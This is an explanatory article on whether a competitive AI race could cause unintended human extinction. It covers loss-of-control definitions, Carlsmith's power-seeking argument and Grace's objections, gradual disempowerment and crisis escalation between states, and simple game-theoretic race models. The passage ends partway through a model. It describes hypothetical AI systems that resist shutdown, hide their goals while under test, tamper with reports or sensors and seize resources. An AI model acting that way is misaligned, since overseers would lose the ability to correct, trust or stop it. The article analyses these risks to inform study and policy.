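# Could an AI race cause human extinction that nobody intended?

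## The claim, its four steps and its terms

An AI race is a competition in which each developer or state gains by building more capable artificial intelligence before its rivals do. Some philosophers, economists and AI researchers argue that such a race could kill everyone, even though nobody taking part wants that. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China would leave less time for safety research, draw resources away from it and discourage the two countries from working on it together. One of them might then build a system that people cannot control, which could lead to human extinction. Much the same reasoning applies to companies.

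The claim is that competition makes human extinction appreciably more likely than it would be if the same developers built the same technology under a limit on speed that bound them all.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces the fear of machines taking over to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and to Alan Turing in 1951. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added the idea of machines that design better machines. Competition entered the argument later, largely through the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned in 2014 that rival teams might each cut their investment in safety to the minimum. By 2023 the heads of several AI companies had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

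### The four steps

1. Rivals race. When Microsoft launched an AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today", a remark that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, cite as a sign of competition between companies.
2. Racing makes them accept more risk, or hand more decisions to AI, than they would if all could slow down together. Vold and Harris retell an example of Bostrom's, a safety mechanism that engineers can fit only when a system is already far along. Fitting it takes time, and a team that stops to do so probably loses its lead to a team that skips the work.
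3. Humans lose control. Operators order a shutdown, say, and copies of the system go on running on computers that the operators cannot reach.
4. Extinction follows. A system that nobody can stop uses up resources that people need in order to live. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with a hydroelectric project: whoever floods the valley has nothing against the ants whose hill is in the way.

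The argument needs every step, but some steps can happen without the others. Companies might race while governments do not. Rendall and colleagues themselves think it far from clear that China is racing toward superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race could provoke one. A race might also make developers careless without anyone losing control of an AI system. And people might lose control of a system built by a single, unhurried developer, in which case steps 3 and 4 would happen without a race.

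### What "nobody intended" means

In this argument, no company, government or individual aims at extinction, but some may know they are risking it. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who put the chance of losing control over superhuman AI weapons at 10 percent, and the chance of losing a war without them at 99 percent. Leaders who see the war as a struggle for survival may accept the 10 percent risk, even if it includes the end of their own people. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) mathematically models two such rivals, each aware that a failed system would ruin both. They deploy anyway, because a failure would ruin a rival who waited just as surely as the one who deployed.

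The claim excludes deliberate misuse. In 1995 members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo, hoping to end the world, released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. If a similar group used an AI system to design a pathogen that killed everyone, the extinction would be intended. It would therefore fall outside the claim, even if competition between developers had given the group access to the system sooner.

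"Accident" isn't quite the right word either. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) pointed out in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that analysts tended to sort harm from AI into misuse and accidents, and that some dangers, such as AI's effect on nuclear deterrence, fit neither category. Vold and Harris use the term structural risk for dangers that arise from the way a technology changes the setting in which people act. People disagree about whether that term excuses anyone from blame. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant places catastrophes caused by negligence between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, replies that "accident" already implies blame, as it does for Boeing over the 737 MAX, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person was at fault. The claim about an AI race doesn't need to settle the question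 of blame, because it covers both reckless and blameless developers as long as they didn't intend extinction.

Extinction counts as unintended if no human wanted the deaths, whatever the AI system's own aims. The system might kill people as a side effect, or to prevent them from interfering with its objective, a possibility that Vold and Harris also discuss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a system could do harm on this scale without consciousness or hostility, through a badly specified objective or a careless deployment.

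### Superintelligence, misalignment and loss of control

Much of the debate concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Some writers expect the first superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Right or wrong, that expectation is a large part of why coming second seems intolerable.

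Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals other than those its developers meant to give it. Vold and Harris use a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up. The robot can score highest by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. They caution that it is not obvious that such tricks in simple systems are evidence of what far more advanced systems will do.

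Loss of control is the state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or stop AI systems whose actions matter to them. A misaligned robot does limited harm while somebody can still switch it off. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveyed definitions in the literature and found them too diverse to yield a common one. Much of the variation concerns whether people can regain control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which systems are outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), requires that regaining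 control be extremely costly or impossible. A model that its operators could not shut down for one afternoon would arguably qualify under the European wording, but it would not qualify under the other two because the operators regained control.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control much more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can therefore lose some control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. On this account, control comes in degrees, one group can keep it while another loses it, and AI well below superintelligence can erode it. These are reasonable points about control in general, but they also mean that humans can have "lost control" in situations nowhere near a catastrophe.

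People could lose control of AI in two ways, and a race could speed up both. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that defeat human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to supervise properly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists competitive pressure among the reasons for such delegation, but concentrates on active cases in which a system seeks power, on the ground that a system that resists correction is the hardest to recover from. A developer in a hurry might cause active loss by releasing a misaligned system. Passive loss can occur even when no system is misaligned. In a story by Hendrycks and colleagues, generals who would rather automate less give AI systems more and more authority to retaliate because they do not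 trust the other side to hold back.

### Three endpoints that people run together

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes that writers often group together as "existential catastrophe". Human extinction is the death of every living human. In irreversible collapse, some people survive, but humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humans may be numerous, healthy and even rich, but they have permanently lost any real influence over the future.

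Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another, because each could fail to happen for its own reasons. People live in many places, depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and can adapt. A disaster that destroyed every government and killed billions would therefore not cause extinction unless something else killed the survivors. Vold and Harris note, for example, that the world's nuclear arsenals could cause unprecedented death tolls, but that experts assign a relatively low probability to extinction from a nuclear war, partly because the war would have to cause it mostly indirectly, through ruined land and scarcity in the years afterwards.

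Some notation makes the gap plain. Let F be some dangerous process that AI sets off, and let Q be the probability that humanity avoids extinction given that F has happened. Sienicki and Sienicki define the probability of extinction given F as 1 − Q, so the risk of extinction by this route is

P(F) × (1 − Q).

An experiment in which an AI system evades its overseers may be a reason to raise P(F), but it doesn't change Q. Collapse and disempowerment have their own versions of Q, which depend on other things, such as whether survivors keep the knowledge to rebuild or whether institutions can still take back decisions they have delegated. An argument that people would survive therefore doesn't show that they would stay in charge. Even irreversible loss of control need not kill everyone, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* observes; it might leave people alive and marginal indefinitely.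 Estimates of "existential risk" from AI normally cover all three endpoints, so they give at most an upper limit on the risk of extinction.

### What the race itself adds

Advanced AI might be dangerous even if one careful institution built it with no rival in sight. That danger belongs to the technology. The race's own contribution is a difference:

P(extinction | racing) − P(extinction | the same technology under coordination).

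*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly treats race dynamics as a factor that amplifies risk independently of any particular way AI might fail. Comparing a race with a world that never builds advanced AI would give a higher estimate of the added risk, but most of that risk might have nothing to do with racing.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates a difference of this kind for an invented scenario with three companies. The scenario covers Gan's "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule on how much computing power each may put into research, the period lasts 69 months and the probability is 4.1 percent. The race therefore adds about 71 percentage points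 to the probability of catastrophe.

Two things lead the companies to depart from the common rule. One is the prize for arriving first, and the other is what Gan calls the hazard externality. Hazard is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe over a year. The externality arises because a company that speeds up raises the hazard for everybody but considers only the risk to itself.

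These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of real-world risk. Gan takes the 75 percent, which is a judgement, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also runs the model with 25 percent. The gap also depends on what racing is compared with. Gan's common rule maximises the companies' joint payoff and ignores losses to everyone else, while Tan compares racing with the choice of a social planner who counts the ruin of both rivals. Catastrophe in Gan's model means a catastrophic failure or loss of control, so the model does not give the chance of extinction. If one in ten such catastrophes killed everyone, with or without a race, the race would add about 7 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If the share were one in a thousand, the race would add less than a tenth of a point.

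Under this definition, the difference can be zero or negative. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In Gan's model, pacing lets people reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but they also spend more months living with dangerous systems at that level. If all the danger came from having AI in use, at a constant underlying rate, and none from the jump to stronger models, pacing would only lengthen the exposure.

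### Which evidence bears on which step

Nobody has observed an extinction of this kind, so the evidence is indirect and most of it covers only one or two steps. Reasoning from premises can cover all four steps, but by itself it shows only that they could follow one another. Mathematical models mostly assume that rivals race and calculate how much risk they then accept, which is step 2. The record of earlier arms races and the conduct of today's companies and governments bear on steps 1 and 2. Experiments with people bear on step 2 alone. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged behind an opponent showed a stronger tendency to choose the unsafe option. That result has no bearing on whether anyone could control the AI at the end of a real race. Evidence on loss of control, step 3, comes from experiments on AI systems and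 from incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions. Scenario studies, which examine whether any such disaster could cause human extinction, bear on step 4. Expert judgements can concern any step or the whole chain, so it matters what the experts were judging. One of the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expects market forces to push firms to release models even when the firms understand that outsized harm is probable. That judgement concerns step 2, and a reader could accept it while thinking extinction nearly impossible.

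## Arguments for how an extinction nobody chose could come about

Writers on the subject describe three main ways competition might lead to people losing control. A developer in a hurry could build a single misaligned system that nobody can stop. Companies, armies and governments could gradually hand their decisions to AI, because those that delegate outcompete those that don't. Or a crisis between states could escalate through automated forces and the fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage.

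### One misaligned system, built in haste

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is concerned with AI systems that have three properties. They beat the best humans at tasks that confer power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. And they understand, well enough to plan with it, what gaining power over people would allow them to do. Somewhat simplified, the argument runs:

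1. Training can give such a system goals that its developers did not intend.
2. Power and survival would help the system to achieve most of those goals.
3. It is much harder to build a system that will never seek power in unintended ways than to build one that will, but that looks good enough to deploy.
4. Somebody deploys a power-seeking system, and it is capable enough to defeat every attempt to correct or stop it.

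Training might produce unintended goals because developers reward a system for what it does, regardless of its reasons. Rendall and colleagues note that many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a company trains a system to handle complaints and rewards it whenever customers report that they are satisfied. The system might learn to solve the customers' problems, or to obtain good reports by any means that works. Nobody could tell which it had learned until it found a way to edit the reports.

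In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that an AI system seeking only influence would also do well in training, because doing well would get it used. He suggests that such systems might be common, since influence is useful for many different goals, while the goal developers intend is much more specific. But he adds that training changes a system gradually, so developers may arrive at one that does roughly the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to fake good behavior. He doesn't claim to know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems.

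Carlsmith distinguishes bad goals from bad performance. A trading system that loses money because it misjudges a share price may still have exactly the goal its owners wanted. He also argues that not every bad goal threatens humanity. He imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, supplies only town A, although its designers meant it to supply town B as well. This could be very harmful for town B, but the system would become dangerous on a larger scale only if it began, for example, to break into other computers for extra processing power or to resist engineers trying to disconnect it.

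Carlsmith argues that a system would seek power because power is, almost by definition, useful for achieving objectives. Agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, an idea usually called instrumental convergence. Carlsmith takes a list of these intermediate goals from Nick Bostrom, who built on work by Stephen Omohundro. It includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Even a system that doesn't value survival for its own sake would have reason to avoid being switched off if it worked out that it couldn't finish its task otherwise.

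Carlsmith gives the example of an OpenAI experiment that trained two teams of simulated players to play hide-and-seek, rewarding the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. The players learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps, though they got no direct reward for touching them. The simulated world was very simple, as Carlsmith says, and it is unclear how much planning the players did. The result makes it plausible that training can teach a system to grab useful resources, but it doesn't show much more than that.

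A system that planned far enough ahead would also have a reason to hide its goals while its developers could still change them, which makes testing less informative. Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned if no physically possible input would lead it to misbehave because of its goals, and practically aligned if none of the inputs it actually receives would do so. Practical alignment is enough to avoid disaster, but to achieve it developers have to predict which inputs the system will receive, including those that reveal it is no longer being tested. Rendall and colleagues report that leading systems can already often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes adapt their behaviour.

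Haste matters most to the third premise, the gap between a safe system and one that only looks ready to deploy. Besides the loss of time and money for safety work, Rendall and colleagues expect a race to promote secrecy, which would give outsiders less chance to find mistakes. Another problem is the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors determines the outcome for all of them. Suppose five developers each have a dangerous system and an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it to be safe. The chance that at least one of them deploys is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Developers who weren't in a hurry would face this problem too, but haste would probably raise each developer's chance of error above 10 percent.

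Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should race hard to build a lead, then use part of that lead to work on alignment. That could work if the leader knew how large its lead was and was willing to give some of it up when winning seemed closest. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would be willing, because the Trump administration has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also doubt that China would simply wait.

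### Would it really seek power?

Grace (2022) sets out the most thorough doubts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She thinks the argument conflates two ideas of what it is to have a goal. One is utility maximisation, in which an agent always chooses the action with the highest expected value, according to some fixed measure of how good outcomes are. Such an agent has reason to seek anything that raises this value, potentially including all the resources there are. But a system can also tend to bring about a result without maximising utility. Grace imagines a household robot built from a huge number of rules of the form "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It tidies the house reliably, but nothing in it would lead it to look for strange new ways of making houses tidy.

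She also thinks that customers would often prefer the milder systems. If strong maximisers tend to cause trouble, they will cause small troubles before large ones, and buyers will notice. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. An AI system whose job was to make Walmart profitable might draw up plans and forecast sales without considering manipulating everyone's brains.

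One common response is that an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent, and so will drift toward maximisation. Grace isn't convinced that such corrections have to lead there. For example, an agent might prefer apples to bananas, rate bananas equal to oranges, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and lowers them to the level of pears, its preferences are still circular.

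The best reply to Grace avoids the notion of utility. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some outcome, however it works inside. A system can drive a car from one place to another without any odd plans. But if people want a system to prevent all disease, which nobody currently knows how to do, it must find new methods to succeed, and many of the available methods involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes tasks harder. For example, an election is harder to win against an opponent who has equally good AI.

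It is a good reply, but it shows only that dangerous plans would be among a system's options, not that the system would choose them. One part of Grace's case is out of date. She thought demand might stay with systems that turn a prompt into text or a picture, but companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and Rendall and colleagues describe coding agents as crucial to AI engineering. Her question about how relentlessly such agents pursue their goals is still open.

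Grace also objects that an AI's goals might be wrong but close enough. AI systems learn what human faces look like and hardly ever leave out the nose, so perhaps they could learn human values about as well. Jenner and Treutlein answer that imitating examples is different from optimising. A system that searches for the image its own face detector rates highest doesn't produce a face. Similarly, a system that searches for the outcome people rate highest may find one in which it has tampered with the sensors so that everything looks fine. Small errors spread evenly over all situations might be harmless, but an error that is tiny in ordinary situations and enormous in one unusual situation is dangerous if the system has a reason to look for that situation.

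Finally, gaining power may take too much effort. Grace, for example, would like some good romance, and taking over the universe would presumably help, but it would take so much effort that she never considers it. Whether an AI system would consider it depends on how easily it could take over and how far ahead its goals extend. Jenner and Treutlein think that goals that extend a few years ahead are enough, because a sufficiently capable system could take over within a year, so their argument depends heavily on how capable the system is.

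### Does the more intelligent side win?

AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* calls one popular short argument the second species argument. According to this argument, humans dominate other animals because of their superior cognitive abilities, so if AI surpasses humans in these abilities, humans will lose control of the future.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in the magazine *Noema* after the 2023 statement on extinction risk, think this argument gets nature wrong. In the Late Devonian period, spreading plants probably changed the atmosphere and helped wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of them likely more intelligent than a plant. One species destroys another by competing for resources, hunting it, or altering its environment, and they argue that current AI does none of these to humans. Grace adds that elephants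 are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them.

They are right about the shortcut, but the argument doesn't need it. Carlsmith calls the comparison with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight", since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. His case rests on the claim that a capable planner with the wrong goals would actively work against people who tried to stop it, and facts about Devonian plants don't count against that claim. Contamination from a nuclear accident, by contrast, is hard to clean up but doesn't try to avoid being cleaned up.

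Richards and colleagues have a stronger point about dependence. AI systems rely on people for mining, shipping, chip factories and power stations. A superintelligent system would know this, so it would have a reason to keep people alive until machines could run the whole economy. Building such an economy would take a long time and give people many chances to intervene. This is a serious objection to a sudden extinction, but a weaker one to loss of control, because a system could control the people it depends on, as farmers control their cattle. A race also puts in doubt whether people would use their chances to intervene.

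Intelligence may also give an AI system less power than the argument assumes. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Humans are powerful largely because they share and accumulate discoveries, and a genius in the Stone Age would have struggled to fetch a pot of water. One system somewhat cleverer than one person therefore shouldn't be able to overpower a civilisation. Jenner and Treutlein accept much of this but reply that developers won't stop at systems that are only somewhat cleverer. Grace herself expects that AI systems could be better than people at absorbing human knowledge and at coordinating with one another.

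How quickly could the gap open? Some writers expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems, and so on. A simple equation shows what is in dispute. Let A be the capability of AI systems, and suppose they improve themselves at the rate

dA/dt = cAʳ,

where c is a positive constant and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. If r is greater than 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. If r equals 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is less than 1, the doublings get slower and slower, even though the feedback loop never stops working. As Grace says, finding a feedback loop doesn't establish that it is a fast one. Technology has been helping to improve technology for centuries.

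*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), by the philosopher David Thorstad, makes the fullest case for slow progress. Rendall and colleagues list it among what may be the strongest arguments against an explosion. Good ideas tend to become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, and a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part. An AI system that thinks a thousand times faster may still have to wait for a chip factory. These are reasons to expect a low r in the equation.

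The best reply is that the danger doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith deliberately builds his case without one, and Christiano is worried even if people have several years to adapt. That seems right, but slow growth would give developers more chances to catch a flawed system while it was still weak. It would also make a decisive advantage less likely, which removes some of the reason to race. If Thorstad is right, a sudden takeover by one system becomes much less plausible, and gradual routes matter more.

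On the whole, the premises remain plausible despite these objections, but none is certain. Hadshar (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, where she argues that the evidence doesn't justify near-certainty on either side, whether that power-seeking AI gravely threatens humanity's future or that it is no threat at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more confident, arguing in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. That level of confidence requires every premise to be close to certain, and Grace's objections make that doubtful.

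### Many systems that gradually replace human decisions

Christiano doubts that failure would look like a powerful, malicious system taking its creators by surprise. He and others describe a slower process:

1. AI systems come to make many decisions faster, more cheaply or better than people do.
2. Organisations that let them do so outcompete those that don't.
3. The systems pursue targets that match what people want only roughly, and the match gets worse as the systems get better at hitting the targets.
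4. Eventually people depend on the systems so heavily that they can no longer correct them or switch them off.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes a scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Technology companies sell software that helps managers run their businesses. The software turns out to do nearly all of a manager's job, including some tasks that require soft skills, such as settling disputes among staff. Companies that hand over their management to the software make deals faster than companies that don't.

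An example with invented numbers shows how strong the pressure could be. Two building suppliers start at equal size. One requires a person to approve every contract and grows by 5 percent a year. The other lets software approve them in seconds and grows by 25 percent a year. After ten years, the cautious supplier is 1.6 times its original size and the automated one is 9.3 times, so the cautious supplier's share of their combined business has fallen from half to about 15 percent. Most of the industry's decisions have passed to machines, even though the cautious supplier's managers never changed their minds about the risks and may have been right.

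In Critch's story, the automated companies then begin to trade mainly with each other, in what he calls a production web. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. In another version the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose significance. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. Since goods are plentiful and cheap, nobody can make out a legal case that consumers have suffered harm. By the time people agree that something is badly wrong, they rely on the web for their basic needs, and shutting it down would mean something like a civil war. (In the story, the companies go on to use up the farmland, water and oxygen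 that humans need. Whether anything like that could kill everyone is a separate question.)

Critch changes the order of events between versions of his scenario to argue that it doesn't matter whether management or engineering is automated first, or which company does it. He compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Fixing or closing one company would therefore achieve little. He recommends both building AI agents that strongly prefer to preserve humanity's place and reducing the competitive pressure.

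Christiano explains why the targets would drift. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, because reports are easy to count. For a while, reported crime and actual crime fall together. But a sufficiently powerful system could do better on the measure by hiding information, suppressing complaints and creating a false sense of security. People would notice some of these failures and improve the measures, but as the system grew more complicated, they would need AI to improve the measures too. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

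Generals could also automate their armies because they do not trust the other side to hold back. Christiano imagines military leaders one day issuing an order and finding that nothing happens. In his scenario, they respond at once, but their response has to go through the same automated institutions.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and others, argues that people might not be able to regain control by voting or bargaining. States and markets serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI could supply the work, the fighting and the revenue, governments and companies would have much less reason to listen to anyone who objected. This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

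Dan Hendrycks explains AI competition in evolutionary terms in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection occurs wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. AI systems meet these conditions because they vary, developers base new systems on successful old ones, and users abandon unsuccessful ones. Hendrycks expects this process to favour systems that gain influence at human expense.

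An obvious objection is that people design AI systems. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI. People have selectively bred dogs for thousands of years, and most dogs are friendly. Richards and colleagues add that natural selection itself very often produces cooperation between species.

The reply is that people do choose, but under pressure and with poor information. A breeder can see which dogs bite, but Christiano warns that if buyers favour AI systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence. The evolutionary analogy therefore depends on two further claims: that obedience is a competitive disadvantage, and that buyers can't reliably tell real obedience from a good imitation. If either is false, selection by customers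 should produce systems that are more like dogs, so the presence of selection alone is not evidence of danger.

The same point limits Critch's story. If aligned software can run a company as well as any other software, an aligned company can automate completely, keep up with its rivals and still serve its owners, so competition doesn't eliminate it. The story therefore works only if aligned systems are slower, more expensive or later to arrive, or if the companies harm people other than their owners, as polluters do now.

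Grace also points out that most of the argument for catastrophe still seems to hold if "AI systems" is replaced with "corporations". Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, seek power, and can do things far beyond any individual. Yet people do not generally regard them as a threat to human existence. Jenner and Treutlein reply that corporations consist of people, who coordinate imperfectly and can't scale up their abilities as AI systems can. That is a fair difference, but this route removes the safeguard of relying on people, because software replaces the employees who might have refused an order.

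The replacement might be slower and less complete than Critch imagines. Grace points out that employers have a reason to avoid workers they can't trust, and that a person with good AI tools may do nearly as well as an independent AI agent on large, important tasks, where a short delay hardly matters. AI Impacts notes that people already own software that is far better than they are at many things, and this hasn't made them powerless. These points are more convincing for decisions that allow time for a check than for trading, cyber defence and combat, where speed is most of the advantage.

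### A crisis between states

In the two routes so far, AI systems end up with goals that people didn't choose, or institutions stop needing people. Rendall and colleagues describe a danger that requires neither. They do not present it as a single chain, but its parts fit together like this:

1. Rival states automate their forces, because the side that decides faster has an advantage.
2. Neither side can measure the other's AI well, so they disagree about who is stronger.
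3. Each fears that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage, and sees a reason to strike before that happens.
4. In a crisis, automated systems or frightened leaders escalate faster than anyone can stop them.

The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system went some way toward automating even the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Several nations have since given assurances that humans will keep that decision, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this, and think a weaker state losing ground might find automation especially attractive. Automated systems could inherit the biases of the people whose data trained them, and an adversary might manipulate them. The systems might also miss things that people grasp intuitively. Kenneth Payne, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, suggests that software that assumed a perfectly rational opponent might have made mistakes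 in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

Uncertainty about each side's strength adds to the danger. States can use satellites to count missiles and aircraft, but they can't measure AI capability that way. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its defences, and both sides might go to war believing they would probably win. AI might also help one side find the other's submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even those of a superintelligence. But leaders who believed a first strike would work could be just as quick to launch one even if they were wrong.

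The premise about striking first is the weakest, and Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt it. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack on a rival's data centres might not destroy its programme. The two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless research. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a government might do so again if it saw its rival's AI improving explosively. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a crisis to begin. AI could also reduce the danger by helping to monitor arms agreements or making fewer errors than tired and frightened officials. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that the overall effect is very hard to predict.

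This route fits the four steps awkwardly. If automated forces escalate and commanders can't call them back, people have lost control of AI, perhaps for only an hour, but that could be enough. If leaders order the attack out of fear, no one has lost control of an AI system and the route skips step 3, though the deaths would still be unintended. The crisis could also set off the final stage of the gradual route. Christiano thinks an unrecoverable failure of automated systems would probably come during a conflict between states or some other shock, when many systems face unfamiliar conditions at once.

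### Which of these needs a race

The crisis depends most directly on rivalry, since it would not occur without hostile states. Only the fear of a decisive advantage requires a race to build more capable AI. Without such a race, two hostile states could still blunder into the same war if they bought adequate software and used it to automate their forces.

The gradual route depends mainly on competition among those who use AI. Even if one unhurried developer sold the same management software to every company in the world, each company would still have reason to hand over decisions before its rivals did. An agreement among developers to go slowly would delay this without removing the incentive. Some delegation would happen even without competition. AI Impacts lists an argument in which people give most decisions to AI systems simply because the systems decide better. People without rivals could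 more easily take those decisions back if they noticed the need in time.

As the case of the single, unhurried developer showed, an AI system can become misaligned without a race. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, separates the problem of controlling AI from the problem of getting people to coordinate. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano lists factors that make the danger worse and says that removing almost any one of them would still leave some risk.

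How much a race adds to the risk depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, even hurried developers will manage it, and racing does little harm. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that present methods would fail no matter who used them, slowing down would help only if someone used the time to find better ones. Racing matters most if the difficulty is between these extremes, where a few more years of work would prevent a failure.

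## Mathematical models of an AI race

Suppose two companies are each building a very powerful AI system, and each can be careful or go fast. Winning is worth 100 to a company, losing is worth 20, and a disaster is worth 0 to both, whoever causes it. (All the numbers here are invented.) If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 2 percent. If only one goes fast, it wins 90 percent of the time, but the risk rises to 10 percent. If both go fast, the chances of winning are even again and the risk is 20 percent.

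When both are careful, each can expect 0.98 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 58.8. The same calculation gives the other values for a company, depending on what its rival does:

| | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 58.8 | 25.2 |
| **Company goes fast** | 82.8 | 48 |

Going fast has the higher payoff in both columns. So both companies go fast and get 48 each, although each would have got 58.8 if both had been careful. They run ten times the risk, and neither is more likely to win than if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Its outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither company can do better by changing only its own choice.

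If the risk when both companies go fast is p, each can expect 60 × (1 − p), while a company that switched to being careful would get 25.2. Mutual racing therefore stops being stable once p passes 58 percent. Above that level, if a single fast company still creates only a 10 percent risk, the stable outcomes are those in which one company races and the other holds back, because each would rather race when the other is careful. Mutual care becomes stable only when the risk from one fast company exceeds about 36 percent.

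If the risk is 40 percent when one company goes fast and 60 percent when both do, going fast against a careful rival is now worth 55.2, less than the 58.8 from both being careful. But being careful against a fast rival is worth 16.8, less than the 24 from both going fast. Both companies being careful and both going fast are therefore stable outcomes, and each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

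The models in the literature, which bear mainly on step 2, replace these invented numbers with variables.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety, and chance gives it a capability between 0 and µ. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

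A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins when e = 0, and think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

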